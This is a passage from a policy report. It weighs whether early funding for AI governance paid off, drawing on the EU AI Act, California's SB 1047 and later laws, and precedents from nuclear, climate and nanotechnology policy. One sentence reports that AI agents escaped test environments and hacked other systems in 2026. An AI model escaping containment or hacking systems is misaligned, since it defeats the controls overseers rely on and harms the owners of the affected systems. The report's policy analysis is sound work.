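A longer-lasting harm appeared in April 2026, when Anthropic withheld a model called Claude Mythos Preview from the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* compares that decision with OpenAI's over GPT-2. Anthropic had much stronger evidence than OpenAI had, including thousands of serious vulnerabilities and a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The software developer Simon Willison said that calling a model too dangerous to release is a good way to build excitement, but he expected the caution was justified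 this time.

Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* that Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public in June. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Marcus then reminded readers of GPT-2 and accused Anthropic of having "played the media like a fiddle". So critics can remember a premature warning for seven years and use it against a better one. Even so, the evidence about Mythos convinced many people who had good reason to be suspicious.

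In its GPT-2 announcement, OpenAI suggested that governments should monitor the effects of AI more systematically and measure what the systems could do. This suggestion still looks sound. Clark still agreed with it in 2024, and the AI safety institutes that Britain and the United States set up in 2023 do much of this work. Musk similarly proposed, as a first step, an agency that would learn about AI before anyone regulated it. A donor who funded advocacy for such measures in 2017 would not have had to predict which system would matter.

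### Whether regulation was feasible before ChatGPT

Neither warning led to a significant American law, and it is hard to know whether more money would have changed that. In late 2023, people worried about AI risk argued about a closely related question on LessWrong, an online forum that hosted much of the early discussion of AI safety.

An OpenAI employee suggested that the more seriously people take artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human abilities across most tasks, the more seriously they take the risk. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton became more concerned after they came to see AGI as a real prospect. Officials needed a similar shock, so the wave of interest in regulation could not have come before ChatGPT. If this is right, a large lobbying budget in 2018 would have achieved very little.

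The same employee nevertheless thought that the most pessimistic people in the field had been far too gloomy about governance before ChatGPT, and that those working in Washington had been too cautious after it. Someone can consistently believe that nobody could have passed a law in 2018 and that people should have prepared for a time when somebody could.

Another participant was pessimistic about policy from about 2018 to 2021 because they knew of no policy that seemed likely to help. They disliked watching people pursue positions of power without any idea of what to do with them, but found it more acceptable if those people admitted this and planned to work out their recommendations later. After ChatGPT, the participant conceded that alarming developments had changed the politics more than expected, but still thought governments would probably do something catastrophically counterproductive.

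If officials would not listen, campaigns before 2022 were a waste, but a donor could still have paid for policy drafts to use later. If nobody knew what to propose, those drafts would have been poor too. Muehlhauser's experience at Open Philanthropy suggests that not knowing what to propose was a serious problem.

The European Commission proposed a broad law on AI in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT was released and well before the public was excited about AI. This counts against a general claim that regulation was infeasible. However, officials wrote the law for AI systems that each had a particular use.

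### How general-purpose models entered the EU AI Act

The Commission's proposal sorted AI systems into four levels of risk according to their use. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities. It set detailed requirements for high-risk uses, including hiring, credit scoring, policing and border control. Chatbots belonged to a lower level, where the main duty was to tell people they were talking to a machine. The proposal added no new requirements for most other AI.

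A system's risk level depended on its "intended purpose", the use its provider had in mind. ChatGPT has no single intended purpose. Under the 2021 text, OpenAI would have had to tell users that ChatGPT was not a person, but would have had few other duties unless it offered the system for a high-risk use.

The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, negotiate most EU laws, and both can amend the Commission's text. Over the next two and a half years, they gradually added rules for what the final law calls general-purpose AI models.

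| Date | Step | What it meant for general-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission's proposal | No separate category |
| November 2021 | First compromise text in the Council | A new category, but largely exempt |
| December 2022 | Council's agreed position | Some of the high-risk duties, with details to follow |
| June 2023 | Parliament's position | Separate duties for developers of foundation models |
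| December 2023 | Political agreement | Duties for all general-purpose models, and more for the most powerful |
| August 2025 | Duties for new models begin | Developers have to comply |
| August 2026 | Enforcement begins | The Commission can fine developers |

The Council adopted its position six days after ChatGPT's release, but its members had negotiated the text beforehand. Some outside groups, including the Future of Life Institute, had been asking for such rules since 2021. ChatGPT then made the subject the most contested part of the law. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy argued that codes of conduct should replace binding rules on foundation models, and for a few weeks it was unclear whether there would be an agreement.

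The final Act requires all developers of these models to document how a model works, give information to companies that build on it, respect copyright law and publish a summary of the training data, with some exceptions for open models. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them for dangers, reduce those dangers, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. In *Import AI 367*, Clark estimated that this much computing would cost about $7 million, compared with $70 million for 10²⁶, the threshold in President Biden's executive order. The Commission can change the European threshold without a new law, which suggests that the drafters knew such numbers go out of date quickly.

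On 2 August, the European Commission gained the power to evaluate AI models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*).

The older part of the law has been slower to take effect. Most high-risk duties were due to start on the same day. Six days earlier, an amendment called the Digital Omnibus came into force and postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws already cover (National Law Review, 2026, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*). The duties were postponed partly because the technical standards companies needed were not ready.

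### An awkward structure and a ready vehicle

This history gives the lock-in argument some support. Of the Act's 113 articles, 44 are in the chapter on high-risk systems and six are in the chapter on general-purpose models, although a few more deal with enforcing the rules for general-purpose models. The negotiators kept the 2021 structure and added a second one for these models. If a company turns a language model into a tool for choosing job applicants, that company has duties under the high-risk rules, and the model's original developer has duties under the general-purpose rules. National authorities supervise most of the high-risk duties, and the Commission supervises the general-purpose ones.

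The Act also exempts research and testing before a product goes on the market. This seemed harmless when an experimental system could do little outside the laboratory. But in 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. The Commission asked the companies how they contain their models, and some lawyers think the exemption puts such tests outside the Commission's authority, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). The negotiators kept this exemption a year after ChatGPT's release, so waiting until 2023 to write rules would not have prevented the problem.

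The adaptation argument has stronger support, because the EU was already negotiating a bill when language models became important. The Commission had published its first detailed ideas for the law in February 2020. It took 14 months to turn them into a proposal, and the Act came into force 39 months after that. If the Commission had started from nothing in December 2022 and worked at the same speed, the law would have come into force in about May 2027. Public interest might have sped this up, but by 2025 European leaders were more worried about competitiveness than about AI, and a new proposal might have failed completely. Because the EU already had a bill to amend, it needed only a year after ChatGPT's release to agree on rules for the models behind it.

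The old structure did not delay the new rules either. The Commission's power to enforce the duties on general-purpose models began 16 months before the main high-risk duties are due to apply.

For anyone who wanted binding rules on LLMs, the early bill was worth its awkward design, but only because the negotiations were slow. If Parliament and the Council had finished in the summer of 2022, the Act would have barely covered language models, and governments would have had to reopen a law they had just passed. Even a well-meant, well-funded campaign to speed up the Act in 2021 could therefore have done harm. The same money would have been useful if spent on studying GPT-3 and suggesting amendments.

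Philanthropists had little to do with the original structure. Commission officials chose it, partly because EU product-safety law already worked in a similar way.

### Leicht's argument and SB 1047

The third risk is that campaigns create opponents. Leicht, whose essay the lock-in argument draws on, thinks advocates tried to pass more than the political opening of 2022 to 2024 allowed. Part of the reason is that companies notice the paperwork immediately, while nobody's life gets noticeably better when a law prevents a future disaster.

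Leicht also thinks advocates acquired unhelpful allies. In Europe, the open AI Act bill helped them but also associated them with everything else in it. They mainly wanted rules for general-purpose models, but to save the whole Act they had to side with a broad coalition whose other demands were unpopular with industry and right-wing parties. In his view, this used up a lot of goodwill and left a French government eager to obstruct later safety efforts.

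His main American case is SB 1047, a California bill that state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. It covered models costing more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to write and follow safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors, and it would have let the state's attorney general sue them. Musk supported the bill. OpenAI, Google, Meta and many investors opposed it, as did Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had been among the experts responding to Musk in 2017.

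Wiener made several concessions that summer, including dropping a proposed state agency for AI. Most critics remained opposed, and Leicht expected them to return as soon as anyone proposed something similar. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, objecting that it singled out models for their size and cost without considering whether people used them in risky settings. His reasoning was close to the European approach of 2021, so the older framing still had influence almost two years after ChatGPT.

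Amodei had mixed feelings about SB 1047. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he argues that legislators in 2023 and 2024 could not yet know what form the risks would take, so a detailed law might have created pointless work and missed the worst dangers. He says Anthropic has seen this happen repeatedly with its own voluntary safety policy. When it fixes requirements in advance, the ones that turn out to matter least can take up 95% of the effort. His view calls for some caution because he runs a company that such laws would regulate. But by 2026 he was asking for stricter rules than SB 1047 contained, including a government power to block dangerous models.

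### The laws of 2025 and the bills of 2026

Leicht doubted that this campaigning had made a comprehensive safety law by 2028 much more likely. The evidence from the two years since is more favorable to the advocates than his assessment was.

Newsom signed another of Wiener's bills, SB 53, a year after the veto. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's legislature passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in 2025, and Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315. Anthropic supported all three, according to Amodei.

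These laws are much weaker than SB 1047 because they rely mainly on disclosure. The bill's opponents in 2024 therefore avoided stricter rules, though they could not prevent legislation. The bill's defeat also seems to have led to SB 53. After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts that included Li to advise on regulation. They recommended more transparency, and Wiener used their work in drafting the new bill.

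Republicans in the House of Representatives then tried to stop state AI regulation altogether in 2025 by adding a ten-year moratorium to a large budget bill. Axios' *Republican governors want state AI pause out of budget bill* (2025) reports that 17 Republican governors asked congressional leaders to remove it. The governors endorsed President Trump's wish for American dominance in AI but refused to give up their powers "to protect our citizens". The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

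In 2017, a Republican governor told Musk it was too early for rules. Eight years later, 17 Republican governors defended rules their states had already made. Many of those rules cover narrower matters than catastrophic risk, such as faked images, so the governors might not have supported anything like SB 1047. The moratorium's supporters did not give up, and Nextgov's *Republican governor asserts states’ right to legislate AI* (2026) describes the Trump administration's continuing attempts to limit state laws.

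Leicht was right that the opposition would be better organised. In August 2025, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a new political group, Leading the Future, which had more than $100 million to spend against politicians who favoured strict rules. It is unclear how much of this money was a response to SB 1047, because AI companies had become far more valuable and would have had a reason to spend on politics anyway.

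By December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The idea resembles an earlier proposal that failed. In 2023, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed an authority that could audit AI systems before granting a licence, as Jalonick and O'Brien report.

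None of the three proposals is law, and only one Republican had backed any of them. In November, President Trump told foreign leaders that the United States opposes "any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026). So Leicht may still be right about 2028.

New evidence of danger probably did more than past advocacy to produce these bills. Amodei gives much of the credit to Mythos, which showed that AI models could threaten banks and infrastructure, and to public anger about unregulated AI. The break-in at Hugging Face followed in July. The influence of new evidence supports Leicht's advice to wait until the risks are more tangible. But his fear of lasting damage seems exaggerated, because politicians who heard the warnings of 2023 were still willing to act on the evidence of 2026.

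His advice to build institutions first has held up fairly well. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on his first day back in office in January 2025. But the American AI Safety Institute, which Leicht considered one of the main successes of the period, survived, though without the word "safety" in its name.

### Changing a person's agenda, an organisation's and a law

Individuals can change their positions quickly because they need nobody's permission, though not everybody is so flexible. By 2024, Clark had come to oppose several ideas popular among people who shared his concerns, including licences for AI developers. He preferred a few policies that would be good whatever happened to AI. Muehlhauser reversed his weak support for chip subsidies in little more than a year.

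An organisation can change direction only if its leaders, enough of its staff and usually a funder agree. Even so, all six of the early organisations had started work on language models by April 2023.

Changing a law requires a majority, often in more than one chamber, and gives opponents another chance to weaken it. The Digital Omnibus took about eight months from proposal to law, which is fast for the EU. It mostly changed dates, but also added a ban on apps that create fake nude images. Nobody tried to replace the 2021 structure. Clark (2025) explains in *Import AI 410* why reopening a law is unattractive to a politician. The politician has to use up favours to build a coalition, industry fights the law or tries to shape it to its own interests, and political opponents spend the following years looking for its failures.

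Clark has also called policy "a ratchet", because governments rarely give back a power once they have it. Recent events only partly support this. Biden's executive order on AI lasted less than 15 months, and the EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems before most of them had started. Old definitions may last longer than old powers, because businesses complain about burdens but hardly anyone campaigns to change a definition.

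Suppose, as before, that each early dollar that can't be redirected does half a dollar's worth of harm. If 80% of the money spent on training people can be redirected, early spending breaks even when a redirected dollar is worth about 1.4 times a later one. If only 20% of the money spent on getting a law passed can be redirected, a redirected dollar has to be worth seven times as much as a later one. The harm is probably greater for laws too, since a bad law binds everyone, and if it is two dollars instead of half a dollar, the figure rises to 13. These shares are guesses, but the gap between them would have to be much smaller to change the conclusion that early spending is easier to justify for training than for laws.

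The danger also depends on how broad the law is. In September 2017, the House of Representatives passed a bill on driverless cars, but the Senate never approved it. If it had become law, road-safety officials would have enforced it and Congress could still have regulated chatbots separately. A general law on AI with definitions based on driverless cars would have been much harder to work around. A donor who wanted early legislation in 2017 would have taken less risk by supporting narrow laws for known problems.

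## Cases from nuclear, climate and nanotechnology policy

In several fields before AI, funders paid for policy experts whom governments did not yet want. American foundations supported nuclear specialists in the 1980s and climate groups from the 1990s, and the US government paid for research on the social effects of nanotechnology from 2003. These cases are old enough to show what the experts did when circumstances changed.

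### Nuclear specialists and the Soviet collapse

In 1983, Carnegie Corporation of New York started a programme called Avoiding Nuclear War. By 1990 it had spent $50 million, or about $115 million in 2020 prices, slightly more than CSET received from Open Philanthropy. The foundation's president, David Hamburg, thought the problem was that the two superpowers misunderstood each other so badly that a crisis could lead to war.

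About half the money went to work on the Soviet Union. In a review for Carnegie Corporation (2005), Adam Stulberg lists what it bought:

- large grants over several years to Columbia, Stanford, the University of California, RAND and MIT for research and graduate training on Soviet security policy
- training on Soviet domestic politics
- studies of Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms
- joint study groups of American and Soviet scientists
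- retreats and breakfasts at which members of Congress met Soviet specialists
- television documentaries

None of this was meant to prepare for the Soviet Union's collapse. In 1988, Hamburg told Gorbachev that the Cold War could be over by the turn of the century, and Sam Nunn, a Democratic senator who knew the subject well, thought that might be a little optimistic. Three years later, hardliners tried and failed to overthrow Gorbachev, and the attempted coup raised the possibility that a disintegrating state would lose control of about 27,000 nuclear weapons.

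Some of the specialists already knew a lot about how states guard nuclear weapons. Carter, Zraket and Steinbruner (1987) had covered the custody of weapons, early warning and presidential control in *Managing Nuclear Operations*. In November 1991, three months after the coup, two of the three and other colleagues published *Soviet Nuclear Fission* (Carter, Miller and colleagues, 1991), which examined how Soviet control over nuclear weapons might break down. The danger was new, but they could use most of what they already knew.

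Nunn and Les Aspin, a Democrat in the House of Representatives, had meanwhile proposed money for Soviet weapons security and humanitarian aid. Voters disliked aid to the Soviet Union and the White House gave little support, so the two men withdrew the proposal on 13 November. Six days later, Hamburg brought Ashton Carter and two other experts to meet Nunn and the Republican senator Richard Lugar. Carter stayed afterwards to draft a bill with the senators' staff. On 21 November, he briefed 16 senators over breakfast, and on 25 November the Senate voted 86 to 8 for what became the Nunn-Lugar Act.

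The Act authorised $400 million to secure and destroy Soviet weapons. The programme cost less than $3 billion in its first seven years, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nunn Lugar's Unfinished Agenda*. By 2009 it had dismantled or eliminated 7,514 nuclear warheads and 768 intercontinental missiles.

### How much the foundations' money mattered

The foundations give themselves a lot of credit. Carnegie Corporation (2012) says *Soviet Nuclear Fission* led to the Act. The MacArthur Foundation, which had also supported the experts, credits its studies with helping to win the votes.

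Carter's briefing to senators was one of several changes between Congress's rejection of the first proposal and its acceptance of much the same idea weeks later. The new bill had a Republican sponsor and presented the money as national defence instead of aid. Soviet officials and analysts had also been in Washington asking for help, and some participants thought their warnings mattered more than the American research. The historian Benjamin Soskis (2013), in *Nunn-Lugar Report*, notes that many accounts treat the failed proposal as something like the control group in an experiment, as if only the briefing had changed.

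Soskis concluded that Nunn might have passed a similar law without the report, but almost certainly not as fast. Speed seemed important because the Soviet Union dissolved a month after the Senate's vote. But the Pentagon was slow to spend the money at first, so a delay of a few months might have mattered less than it seems from the dates. Soskis also relied mostly on participants' recollections and the foundations' own accounts.

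The foundations probably contributed most by helping researchers and legislators get to know each other. A former member of Carter's Harvard team recalled that Carter had not gone to the meeting to pitch a particular programme. Nunn was looking for policies, the team had some, and without earlier contact between them "these two elements may never have connected at all". Nearly 120 members of Congress took part in the seminars that Carnegie helped to fund. A donor who started in September 1991 could have funded a report by November, but that would not have been enough time to build the relationships that had formed over years.

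Several of the experts later ran the policy they had proposed. William Perry, who had led a Carnegie-funded group at Stanford, became secretary of defense, and Carter became the assistant secretary responsible for the Nunn-Lugar programme. Their careers resemble those of the CSET researchers who joined the Biden administration.

This is the best example for the adaptation argument, but it makes redirection look easier than it was likely to be in AI. In 1991 the politics changed but the weapons didn't, and Carter already understood the warheads. In 2022 the technology itself changed, so a specialist in driverless cars had to learn about an unfamiliar kind of machine before advising anyone on ChatGPT. CSET's work on chips is a closer parallel to Carter's case, because the same chips mattered before and after the change.

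Carnegie also kept some old habits after it renamed its programme Cooperative Security in 1991. Stulberg reports criticism that its grants favoured elite universities, senior officials and Moscow. Ukraine had inherited the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal but got far less attention than Russia. Critics also complained that a preoccupation with catastrophes had drawn attention away from more likely dangers, such as the spread of conventional arms. This resembles imprinting, since a network built to understand the Kremlin continued to focus mainly on it. Stulberg was writing for the foundation, so the criticisms deserve more weight than the praise.

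### Climate money and cap-and-trade

Climate funders had a more detailed plan. In 1991, the Rockefeller and MacArthur foundations and the Pew Charitable Trusts set up the Energy Foundation to pool their grants for renewable energy and efficiency. In 2007, it and five other foundations sponsored California Environmental Associates' *Design to Win*, a strategy that drew on more than 150 experts.

The consultants found that philanthropists were spending about $200 million a year on climate change and recommended an extra $600 million. This would have quadrupled the field's budget, an increase nearly as large as the one this report considers for AI governance. They urged speed because they were worried about a kind of lock-in. China was building two large coal plants a week, and each would run for more than 50 years, so waiting a decade might make the goal unreachable.

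One of their priorities was cap-and-trade, in which the government limits total carbon emissions and issues permits for that amount, and companies that can cut emissions cheaply sell permits to those that can't. In 2008, the Hewlett Foundation committed $500 million, the largest grant in its history, to help create an organisation called ClimateWorks to carry out the strategy, according to the foundation's *ClimateWorks Pursues Sound Economics To Reduce Carbon Emissions*.

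The opportunity for climate legislation came almost immediately. Barack Obama became president in January 2009, and the House passed a cap-and-trade bill that June. But the bill's supporters could not find 60 votes in the Senate, and Democratic leaders gave up in July 2010 without holding a vote there.

### What the funders got wrong

Two scholars blamed the funders' approach, for different reasons. In *Strategic philanthropy in the post-Cap-and-Trade years*, Nisbet (2018) argued that foundations had defined climate change mainly as a pollution problem, to be solved by a carbon price and a shift to renewable energy and efficiency. Foundations associated with this strategy distributed more than $368 million between 2008 and 2011. Over half went to 25 groups, most of them national organisations that specialised in law, policy analysis and negotiation. Nuclear power, carbon capture, adaptation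 to a warmer climate and grassroots organising received little.

Theda Skocpol, a Harvard political scientist, was more interested in political strategy. Her *Naming the Problem* (2013) compared the climate campaign with the campaign for health-care reform, which succeeded in March 2010. The main coalition behind cap-and-trade included environmental groups and large companies, and it expected the companies to deliver Republican votes. According to Harvard Magazine's *The failed effort to enact cap and trade legislation* (2013), Skocpol thought the coalition had concentrated on deals in Congress instead of energising its supporters.

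Skocpol thought the funders had tried to win carbon pricing in the wrong way, but she did not reject the policy itself. Legal Planet's *Theda Skocpol on Federal Carbon Policy* (2013) describes her preference for "cap and dividend", in which the government returns some of the money from permits to the public. Voters would then see a benefit at once instead of a promise of less damage later. Her criticism is therefore not evidence that the funders chose the wrong policy.

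In reply to these criticisms, Grist's *Beyond baby steps* argued that getting a bill through Congress is "at best half the battle", because the atmosphere responds to emissions, not to what is politically realistic. A modest carbon price would achieve less in 2013 than it would have a decade or two earlier. Nisbet also cites an earlier study by Delfin and Tang, who examined actual grants and found more variety than the critics had described, including money for local activists.

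The strategy was broader than the critics' summary. California Environmental Associates warned that a carbon price alone would not be enough, because more than 30% of the necessary emissions cuts would cost more than the likely price. They recommended work on power, industry, buildings, transport and forests, and they wanted philanthropists to speed up carbon capture. They also urged foundations not to neglect adaptation, although they didn't study it. This only partly answers Nisbet, whose figures concern the grants, because grants can be narrow even when the plan behind them is broad.

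The choice of cap-and-trade was also reasonable at the time. Grist's *What Theda Skocpol gets right about the cap and trade fight* notes that the three leading Democratic candidates for president in 2007 and the eventual Republican nominee, John McCain, all had cap-and-trade plans. A recession, the Tea Party movement and a well-funded opposition followed. Nisbet reports that libertarian foundations gave conservative groups more than $550 million during the 2000s to oppose most forms of regulation. Better grants might not have overcome these obstacles.

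The funders' commitment to renewables looks wiser now than it did at the time. By 2010, many experts doubted that wind and solar power could replace fossil fuels on their own, and critics wanted more support for other technologies. Solar power then became about 90% cheaper within a decade. The Energy Foundation had helped pass renewable-energy mandates in dozens of states, which gave the industry early customers. A narrow framing can succeed if the technology develops as funders hope, but that is hard to predict when they make the grants.

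The failure is also a problem for the adaptation argument. The climate groups had experienced staff, money, contacts and a prepared proposal when the opportunity came, and they still lost. They influenced the bill's contents but could not secure enough votes to pass it.

### From carbon prices to subsidies

In the five years after 2010, many climate funders redirected much of their money, but they were slower to change which technologies they supported. Nisbet examined 2,502 grants that 19 foundations made between 2011 and 2015. More money than before went to state and city policies, low-income communities, public campaigns and opposition to the fossil-fuel industry. Nearly a quarter still went to renewables and efficiency, and comparatively little went to other low-carbon technologies.

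ClimateWorks also changed its role. *Once the "800-Pound Gorilla," ClimateWorks Charts a New Course* quotes Hewlett's president as saying that ClimateWorks no longer tried to dominate the field and asked how it could best help.

The next major opportunity came in August 2022, when President Biden signed the Inflation Reduction Act. It offered hundreds of billions of dollars in tax credits and other support for clean energy. It had no national cap on carbon, though it charged some oil and gas companies for leaking methane. It subsidised wind and solar power, but also nuclear power, carbon capture and hydrogen, which many climate funders had neglected.

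People from the earlier effort worked on the new law. Gina McCarthy led the Natural Resources Defense Council, one of the main recipients of foundation money in the cap-and-trade years, before becoming Biden's climate adviser. Hal Harvey represented Hewlett on the steering committee for *Design to Win*, then led ClimateWorks, and later founded Energy Innovation, a research firm whose estimates of the bill's effect on emissions helped its supporters argue for it. Newer groups also contributed, including Evergreen Action, which former staff of Governor Jay Inslee's presidential campaign started in 2020. Nobody has shown how much any of these groups changed the result.

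The law is mixed evidence for Skocpol's argument. Activists had made climate change more important to Democrats, but Senate leader Chuck Schumer and Joe Manchin, a Democrat from coal-mining West Virginia, negotiated the final text in private. The Senate passed it 51 to 50 without a Republican vote.

It was also easy to undo. In July 2025, Congress cut short the tax credits for wind, solar power and electric cars in the same budget law from which senators had removed the moratorium on state AI rules. The law kept much of the support for nuclear power and carbon capture. This difference fits the argument of some of the critics Nisbet discusses, who had said that ignoring technologies conservatives liked made compromise harder.

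The climate case gives a donor reason to hope that organisations can change direction, since these ones learned from their defeat. But they had to wait 12 years for another chance.

### Nanotechnology and the fears that faded

Nanotechnology means making materials and devices that are roughly 1 to 100 billionths of a metre across. In 1986, the engineer Eric Drexler described how tiny self-copying machines might consume the living world, a scenario known as "grey goo". The computer scientist Bill Joy repeated the warning in *Wired* in 2000, and Michael Crichton wrote a thriller about runaway nanomachines. Officials also worried that the public might reject nanotechnology as many Europeans had rejected genetically modified food.

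In December 2003, nearly 20 years before ChatGPT, President George W. Bush signed a law to support a nanotechnology research programme. The law required the programme to consider ethical, legal, environmental and other social concerns, including the use of nanotechnology to develop AI that exceeds human capacity. From 2005, the National Science Foundation funded two main centres for the study of nanotechnology in society, at Arizona State University and the University of California, Santa Barbara. Arizona State's first award was about $6 million over five years.

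Neither grey goo nor a large public backlash appeared. Drexler himself argued in 2004 that nanotechnology factories would not need machines that copied themselves. Surveys kept finding that most Americans had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology. The practical question turned out to be whether inhaling tiny particles and fibres harmed people, and it was handled mostly by toxicologists and existing health and environmental agencies.

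The social scientists also worked on subjects other than grey goo. In Arizona, they placed researchers in laboratories to discuss scientists' choices with them as they worked, wrote scenarios of possible futures, and helped organise citizens' forums on human enhancement in 2008. They called their approach anticipatory governance. It was meant to help people prepare for several possible futures without predicting which would happen, so very little of it depended on nanotechnology.

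The two centres closed after about a decade, but their people and methods carried over into other work. Arizona State opened a school for the study of innovation in 2015 under David Guston, who had directed its nanotechnology centre. Researchers there held citizens' forums on NASA's plans for asteroids and, later, on driverless cars. European research funders took up the related idea of "responsible innovation".

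The Wilson Center, a Washington think tank, started a nanotechnology project in 2005 with money from Pew. Its science and technology programme later worked on AI, and Open Philanthropy listed the programme's AI seminars for congressional staff among the work it found helpful.

The nanotechnology researchers redirected about as well as anyone could ask, but they don't seem to have had much influence when governments turned to LLMs in 2023. Few of them had a visible part in the American executive order or the British summit. For the break-even condition, this means that the share that redirected was high, but each redirected dollar may have been worth little in 2023. The centres were academic and far from Washington, and they had produced methods for discussing technology more than rules that officials could adopt. The Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative, which mainly funded universities,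 ran a similar risk of having little influence.

### Flexibility, framings and time

The cases differ in how much freedom funders gave recipients, how many framings the funders supported, and how long the experts had before an opportunity to influence policy arose. Climate has two rows because its organisations had two large opportunities.

| Case | Funding | Framing | Time before the window | Result |
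|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, 1991 | Long institutional grants, then a task force on the new problem | Broad, with work on several parts of the problem | 8 years | Redirected within months; law passed |
| Climate, 2009–2010 | Much of it tied to a shared strategy | Mainly carbon pricing, renewables and efficiency | 2 years after the strategy, 18 after the Energy Foundation began | Kept to the strategy; bill failed |
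| Climate, 2022 | Mixed | Several | 12 years after the failure | Redirected; law passed, partly reversed in 2025 |
| Nanotechnology | Government research centres | Several possible futures | No comparable window | Moved to other technologies; little visible influence in 2023 |

Flexible money helped most where the funder also paid attention. Carnegie's long grants kept teams together, and Carnegie also arranged for experts to meet about the new danger and introduced them to senators. The climate foundations practiced what Nisbet calls strategic philanthropy, which involves closer supervision of grantees. Critics alleged that the Energy Foundation warned grantees who questioned its goals that they might lose their funding. If so, the foundation was discouraging the people most likely to notice a mistake.

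Toma (2022), in *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, also argues that large multi-year commitments allow flexibility that small, restricted grants don't. She wrote because MacArthur was leaving the nuclear field, and she expected a funding gap of about $5 million a year after 2023. Generous funding from a few foundations can sustain expertise for decades, but it leaves the field vulnerable if one of them changes its priorities.

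A funder that supports several framings will spend some money on subjects that may never matter. Carnegie's grants for the study of Soviet domestic politics could have looked marginal in 1985, when missiles were the obvious subject. They became valuable when domestic politics brought down the Soviet state. Nuclear experts had also debated more than arms control. In the mid-1980s, *The Owls' Agenda for Avoiding Nuclear War* called the usual focus on numbers of weapons "far too narrow", since cutting the arsenals in half would still leave thousands. A donor to AI governance in 2017 could have hedged in a similar way by funding work on chips, general-purpose systems and court algorithms at once.

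More framings don't guarantee influence, as the nanotechnology researchers found. Spreading money across many subjects may also leave too few people working on the one that turns out to matter. Carnegie avoided this partly because its subjects all involved the same two countries and the same weapons. The subjects in early AI governance had less in common, since an expert on drones and an expert on bail decisions had little to teach each other.

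The amount of time people had seems to have mattered less than how they used it. The nuclear experts had eight years, as long as the time between Open Philanthropy's entry into AI in 2015 and the Bletchley summit. The Energy Foundation had 18 years before the cap-and-trade bill, long enough to build excellent organisations and become strongly attached to one approach. A very short interval is still risky, because relationships like those the nuclear experts had with senators can take years to build.

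### Why famous cases mislead

Open Philanthropy began its 2020 account of its AI governance grants with Nunn-Lugar, though only as an example of how much good technology governance can do. Funders remember successes like this, and scholars study spectacular failures like cap-and-trade for similar reasons. Hardly anyone writes about a research programme that trained some people, published some papers and ended quietly. Nanotechnology is a partial exception, mostly because its researchers were academics who wrote a great deal about their own field.

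Suppose that foundations start 100 early policy programmes, and 10 of them change direction in time and help to pass an important law. If half of these successes become well known, but only 5% of the other programmes do, a reader will hear of five successes and four or five others. More than half of the well-known programmes will have succeeded, compared with 10% of all programmes. These numbers are invented, but success will look much more common than it is whenever successful programmes are far more likely to become well known.

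Three fields are also too few to show which condition matters most. Funding can be flexible or restricted, framings can be one or several, and the time before a window can be short or long. Of the eight possible combinations, the table has at most four, and two of its rows come from the same field. Carnegie's programme had flexible money, several lines of work and plenty of time, so we can't tell which of these it needed. It also had Nunn, who was already worried about Soviet weapons before he heard Carter's briefing.

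A few cases can still rule out sweeping claims. Carter's team shows that specialists trained on an old problem can be ready for a new one within months, so early funding does not always lock in its first agenda. Cap-and-trade shows that well-funded incumbents can fail even when they get a chance to change policy on the subject they prepared for, though the Inflation Reduction Act shows that such a failure need not be permanent.

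Measuring how often recipients of early funding adapt would require starting from all of a foundation's grants, not just its successes. Carnegie's annual reports record what it funded, so a researcher could take every security grant from 1985 and find out what each recipient was working on in 1992. Soskis began using these reports to total the foundations' spending on the field, but looked at only a few years.
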